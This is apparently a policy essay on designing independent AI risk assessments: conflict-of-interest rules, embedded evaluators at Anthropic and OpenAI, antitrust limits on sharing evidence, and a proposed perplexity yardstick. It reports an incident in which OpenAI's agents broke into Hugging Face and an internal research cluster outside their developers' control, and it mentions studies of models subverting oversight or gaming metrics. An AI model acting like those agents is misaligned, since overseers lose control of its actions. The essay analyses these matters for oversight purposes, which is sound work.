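Recusal means withdrawing from drafting or deciding on a point where one has a conflict of interest. The IPCC built its conflict-of-interest policy around recusal. Its 2007 assessment had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council noted that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors and recommended a strict one. Governments adopted one in 2011, 23 years after founding the IPCC.

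The policy now in force, IPCC (2024), defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. Before authors start work, the scientists who lead their part of the assessment review their conflict-of-interest forms. Someone with a conflict can resolve it by selling the investment concerned or by recusal. Anyone who can do neither may not take part, except that the IPCC may keep an author who makes a "unique contribution" if it can manage the conflict. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

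The IPCC's policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. An author who firmly believes that nuclear power is essential has a bias, and the IPCC handles this by also appointing people who disagree. It would be a conflict of interest if the author stood to make money from a report that favoured nuclear power. The distinction is useful for AI because many good candidates have said publicly that the risks are enormous or that they are nonsense.

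Recusal works well when the conflict covers a small part of the report. An author with a patent on one method of detecting AI-generated images can leave the room while colleagues discuss that method. But recusal works badly for a developer's employee on a report about frontier AI, because nearly every page bears on the employer's interests. The IPCC's policy leaves a lot to the judgement of the people applying it, and they have not treated employment by a company with a stake in the report as disqualifying. For example, Haroon Kheshgi of the oil company ExxonMobil was a lead author on the chapter about ways to limit warming in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C.

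### A limited role

Some participants in IARC meetings are "invited specialists", whose conflicts of interest bar them from taking part in the verdict. They may answer questions and draft text about exposure (who comes into contact with a chemical, where, and how much), but they may not chair a session.

The work is divided according to what a company is likely to know. A manufacturer's chemist can say how much of a substance workers handle, and errors in that figure are fairly easy to catch. In an AI assessment, a developer's engineer could similarly draft the description of how a safety test works or how many people use a model, while others judge how dangerous the model is.

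IARC applies a similar idea among its voting experts. They have often published on the chemical under review, so someone who had no part in a study must write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it. AI assessments, whose authors regularly cite their own papers, could adopt this rule immediately.

The European Medicines Agency has a narrower version called the "expert witness", for rare cases where the only people with the right expertise have disqualifying ties. An expert witness gives written or oral testimony but stays out of the agency's discussions, and the company whose product is under review may question a witness who testifies in person. This protects the agency's experts from informal persuasion by the witness, but they can't ask the witness follow-up questions when they notice a problem later in their discussions.

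A limited role does not satisfy everyone. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, listed conflicts of interest among its complaints about IARC's programme even after IARC revised its rules. Companies that dislike a finding can claim that the assessment was not independent as easily as campaigners can.

### Exclusion

The strictest tool is to exclude people with certain ties. The EU does this for the 60 experts who advise on enforcing its AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that an expert be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term, if the tie could affect the expert's independence. The experts also publish their declarations of interests, which must cover relevant circumstances of close family members, and the European Commission's AI Office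 can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

The panel's powers help explain this strictness. Its members can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert may lead to action against the company, which the company could challenge in court. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence because an expert the medicines agency consulted had ties to a competing product. The court did not require proof that the expert was biased. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warns that AI providers would win similar cases. It also argues that companies have put so much money into think tanks and universities that the Commission cannot meet the AI Act's requirement to "actively manage" conflicts on the panel.

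The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that too few experts would remain. Drug companies raised it when the European Medicines Agency tightened its policy, and their federation warned of "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The objection now looks weaker for AI, because the European Commission filled all 60 places and included people who can evaluate frontier models. Most of the 60 work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society.

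The EU's rule that panel members be "independent from any provider" is narrower than it sounds. It does not mention past jobs or shares. Miles Brundage, one of the panel's members, left OpenAI in October 2024. The medicines agency would restrict someone in his position on matters involving the former employer for three years. The EU's rule also covers an expert's own contracts but does not mention those of the expert's employer. Two other members, Charlotte Stix and Marius Hobbhahn, work at Apollo Research, which relies on developers' cooperation. There are good reasons to want all three on the panel, and their declarations of interest are public.

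### Ties other than company pay

Shares are the easiest of these ties to define. The European Medicines Agency bars anyone who currently owns shares in a drug company from its work, whatever the amount, but exempts diversified funds that somebody else manages. It would be hard to run an AI assessment without the same exemption, since almost any pension fund holds Microsoft and Alphabet. Employees of private AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares that they can sell only at certain times, so a former employee may be unable to sell them before an assessment begins.

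Grants are more common and are treated less strictly. If a company funds an expert's institution, the medicines agency usually allows the expert to take part, but not to lead the evaluation of that company's products. The IPCC's form covers equipment and facilities as well as money. The form for an AI assessment should also cover support other than money, because free computing power or early access to a model can be worth more to an academic than a modest grant, and a company can withdraw either at any time.

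Future jobs are hard to handle because the researcher has no tie to the employer yet. The IPCC counts a pending job application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying one day. The medicines agency requires members to report any intention to work for a company, even before they sign a contract, and removes them from its work from that day. No rule can do much about a young researcher who thinks that a harsh chapter might lose them a job offer three years later, and nobody has to declare such a worry. Because AI companies pay several times what universities do, this worry may be one of the larger influences on the field.

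Ties to campaign groups can also create conflicts of interest. When IARC evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, it limited the American statistician Christopher Portier to the role of invited specialist because he drew a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. IARC's experts found that glyphosate probably causes cancer. Portier later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing its maker, Monsanto. Defenders of glyphosate cited his ties to challenge the finding, even though he had no vote on it.

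Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk depends on a few philanthropic funders who already think the risk is serious. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Under the IPCC's policy, Bengio's warnings about AI would count as a point of view that other authors should balance. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safer by design. Running it is an interest to declare, since a worrying report could help LawZero raise money, but that benefit probably falls short of the "direct and material gain" that the IPCC treats as a conflict.

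Governments' conflicts of interest get the least scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute, which provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. The IPCC's disclosure form covers official positions, and under its policy authors should avoid approving their own text on behalf of a government. But none of these rules treats working for a ministry that promotes an industry like working in the industry itself. Officials rarely get richer when AI companies do well, but an official whose minister has promised a new data centre has a reason to prefer a less alarming report. Assessment organisers could reasonably keep such officials from leading chapters on harm.

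### Four candidates under three rules

Suppose four people apply to help write an assessment's chapter on how often safety tests miss dangerous behaviour in AI models. Ana runs safety tests at a frontier developer and owns shares in it. Boris is a professor whose laboratory receives a grant and free computing from the same developer, under a contract with the university. Chidi left the developer eight months ago and still holds shares. Dana is the paid research director of a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

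The table applies the three rules by analogy, replacing IARC's "chemical" with "AI model". Several answers depend on judgement, and a different committee could reach different ones.

| Candidate | IPCC | IARC | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, developer's employee | Out of this chapter, unless the IPCC publishes an exception | May advise and describe the tests | Out |
| Boris, professor with a company grant | May write, after declaring the grant | Probably may only advise | May write, with a public declaration |
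| Chidi, former employee with shares | May write after selling the shares | May only advise while he holds the shares | Probably may write, with a public declaration |
| Dana, paid campaigner | May write, alongside someone with the opposite view | May only advise, as Portier did | May write, with a public declaration |

The IPCC's policy would let Ana recuse herself from a few paragraphs, but her employer has a stake in the whole chapter, so recusal would leave her nothing to write. Kheshgi's example suggests that a lenient committee might admit her anyway. IARC's approach would keep more of her knowledge, because she could explain why a test gives odd results and the other authors would decide without her what the results mean.

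Whether a rule covers Chidi depends on its wording. The EU's regulation bars contracts with a provider. An agreement about shares or confidentiality might count as a contract, but simply owning shares probably does not. The European Medicines Agency's policy would exclude him until he sold the shares, then restrict his work on his former employer's products until three years after he left. It would also stop Boris from leading work on the products of the company that funds him. It would do little about Dana, because it was written with drug companies and research organisations in mind.

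For a chapter on harm, treating Ana as IARC would, and Boris and Chidi as the medicines agency would, seems the best of these options. It keeps the insider's knowledge available and sets a date from which former employees count as ordinary experts. Dana is the hardest to place. Her employer exists to argue for one answer, and a company would quickly point that out, although she does not profit from a frightening chapter as Ana does from a reassuring one. The chapter would lose little if she were treated like Ana, and the exclusion of company staff would be easier to defend.

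### The chemicals panel

Rules like these are much easier to adopt before anyone knows whom they will exclude. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025, after three years of talks that included disputes over industry's role. Industry groups and others wanted company staff to be eligible to serve as experts and offered to supply data. Allan and colleagues proposed limiting industry to observer status and requiring all authors to publicly declare their interests. Negotiators drew on the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which covers leaders and the authors responsible for a chapter but not those who contribute a section or a figure.

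The founding meeting sent a draft conflict-of-interest policy to the panel's first plenary session, in Geneva in February 2026. More than 700 people attended, but the governments could not agree on rules of procedure, so they never adopted an agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) counted 12 of 50 rules as agreed, while the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) counted 21 of 52. The EU had hoped to work on the conflict-of-interest policy "if time would allow", but the session never reached it because a small group of countries refused to work on anything else until the rules of procedure were complete.

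The latest step was an informal technical meeting on the same draft rules. In late 2026, the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* was meant to explain the outcome to delegates before the second part of the first session. The conflict-of-interest policy was still pending. The panel decides matters of substance by consensus, so any government that wants its chemical industry's scientists to take part can delay a policy that would exclude them.

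### What the UN AI panel discloses

The UN AI panel avoided that deadlock because governments let it write most of its own rules. The drawback is that outsiders cannot see how it handles conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues criticised its July 2026 report for naming donors without amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared the medicines agency's public database, the World Health Organization's disclosure before meetings, and the IPCC's confidential forms. They recommended a public database for the UN panel because the panel's own report warns about the concentration of power in a few AI companies.

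They also argued that disclosure would not be enough and asked for a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal. This is the more important request. By Ressa's account, the members already file declarations. The IPCC keeps its declarations private too, but anyone can read its policy and find out who applies it. A reader of the UN panel's September brief on OpenAI's agents would want to know whether the members from Microsoft and from OpenAI's competitors had helped to write it. With a published recusal rule, the reader could largely work that out, even if the declarations stayed private.

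A useful disclosure can be short, as the article itself shows. A note at the end discloses that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Another discloses that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors. Neither fact refutes the argument, but readers can consider both when judging it.

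Publishing the 40 members' declarations would somewhat reduce their privacy, and a few might resign over it. One member, Bengio, has already accepted this loss of privacy by sitting on the EU's AI panel, whose members' declarations the European Commission posts online.

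## Getting evidence that only the companies hold

Even an assessment panel with no conflicts of interest can judge only the evidence it sees, and developers hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. CFC makers dealt with a similar problem by sending their production figures to an accounting firm. In 2026 the leading AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, although the companies still decide much of what those evaluators may examine and publish.

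### What outsiders cannot observe

Assessors need access to unreleased models, internal test results, records of incidents and data on how people use the products. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, but until recently outside testers often saw only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late misses some of the most severe risks, since a misaligned model could tamper with its successor while still in internal use. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the argument, but an incident at OpenAI supports it. The behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face arose well before there was a finished model to test.

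Internal test results show what a system card leaves out. Outsiders can't tell from a published score how many other tests the developer ran, or whether its monitoring covers everywhere its staff use the model. They need even more information to reconstruct an incident. According to The Decoder, the nonprofit evaluator METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. In a deeper investigation, investigators would also remove parts of the training data to see how they had affected the model's behaviour.

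Usage data are the most neglected of the four. Only the developer can count how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice, or how often an agent ignores an instruction at work. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will add little of this data. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in the companies' published research.

### Reports, tests and disclosure duties

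In its own reports, a company chooses both the evidence and the wording. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

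Outside review of such reports helps by revealing disagreements that an assessor with only the company's report would miss. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

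Government institutes and independent laboratories can test models before release if the developer agrees. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and release candidates. OpenAI reports the assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves it to decide what is relevant. A government institute has more standing than a nonprofit to insist on publishing, but it also needs the developer to invite it back.

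Developers share some evidence with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 covering flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what members share, from testing models to improving safeguards, but informing a public assessment is not one of them. The forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its members, and that it is exploring ways to share information with governments.

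The forum wants governments to keep this voluntary exchange separate from compulsory incident reports. It argues that companies would share less if sharing a near miss could trigger a legal duty. That is probably true, but the separation would leave assessors without the near misses, which are often the best evidence about a rare accident. Since the 1970s, American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and publishes the reports with names removed. An AI assessment could use a similar intermediary.

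Legal duties to disclose evidence give companies less choice, but the evidence mostly goes to government authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the office is to publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself, but it must protect trade secrets. An assessment panel would need its own agreement with these offices to see more than the public does.

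### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR tried a closer arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies approved what METR disclosed about them, and any of them could have left the exercise quietly. METR reported that, apart from what it noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

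Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, went further, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR and comparing the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

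Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude, but their conclusions help only readers who trust them. Anthropic therefore says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

An early test of this approach came on 5 November, when METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work had begun in August, before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate,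 though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. METR was allowed to say that redactions had happened, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much they are missing, but they have to take the estimate largely on trust.

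OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed in advance and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before engineers fix it. People who find security flaws in ordinary software commonly wait about 90 days before publishing them, but a delay that long could make a finding miss the deadline for a yearly assessment.

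The terms vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the study's staff, pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full results will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

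Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential to the pilot.

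Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He is less sure about Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which he thinks looks much like contract work.

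The table compares the channels from the point of view of someone writing a public assessment.

| Channel | Who chooses what outsiders see | Who can hold back publication | Main weakness for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | The company | The public version may be more reassuring than the private one |
| Tests by government institutes | The company and the institute, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | The company may decide which results reach its system card |
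| Frontier Model Forum | The company that shares | Its members | Assessors are not members |
| Legal disclosure duties | Lawmakers, though companies judge which events qualify | The authority, under confidentiality rules | Little detail becomes public |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, to a large extent | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | Readers may get a conclusion without its evidence |
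| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are better for assessors than OpenAI's, mainly because METR relies less on the company to decide where to look. Both companies still control the evidence and can end the arrangement. The most useful term for an assessment panel in either set is the evaluator's right to say what the company refused to give it, because the panel can then discount the findings accordingly.

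### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN AI panel's first brief shows what a panel can do with evidence that only companies hold. The panel had no power to demand documents and no member from OpenAI, so it depended on what others had published. Two accounts of the incident had appeared on 26 August. Fortune (2026) describes them as a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

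The brief seems to have used both METR's investigation and OpenAI's own account. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports the brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which match those in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The brief also says the activity extended to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR had not investigated the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so that statement presumably rests on the company's account.

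OpenAI also supplied the evidence for METR's analysis. It set the seven questions and the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. They eventually had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and those agents were often unreliable.

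OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI paid nothing for the work but provided about $400,000 worth of free computing.

METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and editing, although it stands by its substantive claims. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had this concern, because it would not have depended on invitations.

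The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded from this material that all three conditions for loss of control had occurred together. It added that stopping this incident did not mean people could reliably control AI agents, especially as agents become harder to monitor. The panel said agents are harder to govern than models because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and warns that these may not be enough.

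The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it declined to predict a severe loss of control. Readers can therefore accept the findings about the incident even if they doubt the claims about future agents. This was a sensible way to use one well-documented case, which can show that something is possible but provides little evidence of how often it will happen.

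The panel had weaker evidence for its most serious concern, that current training can give agents goals of their own. METR's report had excluded the earlier incidents in training, so no outsider had yet published a study of how OpenAI's training produced these agents, and the panel relied on wider research instead. The panel's conclusion may well be right, and the November pilots should help to test it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and Apollo is to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert control.

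### Using evidence from companies while distrusting it

In its July report, the panel listed companies' assessments of their own products among the weaknesses of AI governance and called for stronger independent evaluation, according to UN News (2026). Two months later, it published a brief that rested largely on one company's records. A critic could fairly object that the panel relied on the kind of self-assessment it had criticized.

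The answer depends on whether the panel takes records or opinions from the company. METR drew its own conclusions from OpenAI's transcripts of what its agents did, which is different from accepting OpenAI's opinion that its safeguards are adequate. The incident was also embarrassing for OpenAI, and a company is less likely to invent evidence against itself than evidence in its favour. But a company can still choose which records to hand over, and it can admit a smaller fault to draw attention away from a larger one. Alarming evidence can also benefit a company. For example, a report that a developer's models are improving twice as fast as before might worry a regulator and please an investor.

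IARC, the cancer agency, comes close to refusing any evidence that outsiders cannot see, since its experts rely on published studies and other publicly available documents. Under a similar rule, AI assessors would have little to say about the newest models. The IPCC also lets authors cite unpublished sources if they make them available to reviewers. That approach would work for AI if companies let a few reviewers read the evidence in confidence.

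A simpler step is to label where each finding came from. METR already tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. For every major finding, an assessment could state who produced the data, who checked them and what readers cannot check. The table does this for four claims.

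| Claim | Who produced the data | Who checked them | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Activity outside the agreed dates, and a small part missing from the records |
| The activity extended to an OpenAI research cluster | Apparently OpenAI | Not METR, whose scope excluded it | Most of it |
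| Current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals | Many researchers, plus OpenAI's incident records | Other researchers, for the published studies | How OpenAI trained these agents |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Anthropic | METR | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The labels should also affect how strongly each claim is worded. An assessor can state the first claim plainly but should attribute the second with a phrase like "according to OpenAI". For the fourth, the assessor could report METR's range and say that the evidence is mostly confidential. The assessor could also ask whether a finding would still hold if every confidential source were wrong. If it would not, readers should know that before they endorse it.

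### The antitrust obstacle

The evidence would be more useful if developers compared it with each other, but American competition law makes them nervous about doing so. The law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is unlikely to break it, whereas agreeing to postpone new models might. Some safety evidence falls between these two cases. For example, a company that reveals how much computing power it is using for its next model gives assessors valuable information, but also tells its rivals when to expect a competing product.

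On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

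Although the suit is about slowing down rather than sharing evidence, it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any meeting between rivals. It also gives an excuse to any company that would rather not share evidence.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better course for assessments, because an exemption could shelter agreements that have little to do with safety, and Congress might find it hard to withdraw. Regulators could use guidance to state which exchanges they regard as harmless.

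American health care provides a precedent. From the 1990s, the antitrust agencies told hospitals they could normally take part in surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because modern data analysis had made such exchanges riskier than they once seemed. The guidance would have needed changes for AI anyway, because there are so few frontier developers that each could probably work out its rivals' figures from a total.

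An assessment can avoid much of the antitrust risk of sharing evidence between competitors by collecting it from each company separately. The assessors compare the results and publish only what the public needs, and the companies never see each other's files. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information directly with each other, so the Forum had to design its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law.

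### The search for a common yardstick

Even if every company handed over its results, assessors would struggle to compare them. For example, in METR's estimate for Anthropic, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

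In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they proposed a simpler measure, perplexity, at the suggestion of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

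Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Better models score lower, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

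Perplexity is an attractive measure for an assessment because developers already track it in training, it changes smoothly from one model to the next, and a company can publish it without revealing how it built the model. To make their figures comparable, companies would have to use the same passages and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. OpenAI had published perplexity figures for its own models by late November, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign".

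Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI has asked METR to examine for misbehaviour.

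Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. To stay within a limit, a developer could make its model look worse at prediction than it is. For example, it could report the score of a version tuned for conversation, since such tuning often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

These objections are stronger against using perplexity as a limit than against including it in an assessment. A company gains less by distorting one figure among several than by distorting the one that determines whether it may train its next model. If evaluators inside each company measured perplexity themselves, on new passages that the developers had not seen, assessors would have at least one number that was roughly comparable between OpenAI and Anthropic. They would still need tests of long tasks to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

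## Writing findings when experts disagree

Experts who accept the same measurements of AI can still disagree about what will happen next. An assessment then has to describe the disagreement in words that a company and a government can both accept as fair. The wording can make the same set of opinions sound calm or alarming.

### Ways to report a disagreement

Authors can look for one sentence that everybody accepts, give a range, use a fixed set of terms for how sure they are, describe each school of thought, or let a minority sign a dissent. Most reports combine several of these.

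| Form | What readers learn | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| One consensus sentence | What nearly all the authors can accept | Who would have gone further, and in which direction |
| A range | How far apart the estimates are | Where most of them lie |
| Confidence language | How strong the authors think the evidence is | Who would have chosen a different level, and why |
| Named schools of thought | The reasoning on each side | How many experts hold each view |
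| Signed dissent | Who disagrees and on what grounds | Disagreement from people who would rather not sign |

Signed dissents are rare in scientific reports, partly because they look like failure. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences finished a report on cancer from low doses of radiation, which assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose. Several members objected, and the academy stopped distributing the report. A smaller group then revised the estimates using a curve that gave lower risks at low doses. The 1980 version included dissents from Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, who thought the new estimates were too low, and Harald Rossi, a member, who thought they were too high. The episode embarrassed the academy, but readers of the final report could see what the experts disagreed about and roughly how much it affected the estimates.

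### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has the most developed confidence language, meaning fixed words tied to defined levels of evidence or probability. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the current version in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's authors. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but the note gives no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of ratings.

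Confidence is not a probability. If authors can also estimate how probable something is, they use a separate scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
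| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, and say so if it is lower. The two scales measure different things, so someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For AI, an assessor might report robust evidence and high agreement that current models recognise safety tests, but medium evidence and low agreement on whether this changes their behaviour. A regulator would learn more from that than from a single sentence calling the evidence "mixed".

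One problem with the scheme is that readers do not take the words as the IPCC means them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. People took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%, even when they had the official definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped, and any AI assessment could easily do the same.

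Authors also misuse the scales. When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010, it found that authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. One was a widely quoted warning that farm yields in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. Some of these statements were so vague that they were hard to disprove.

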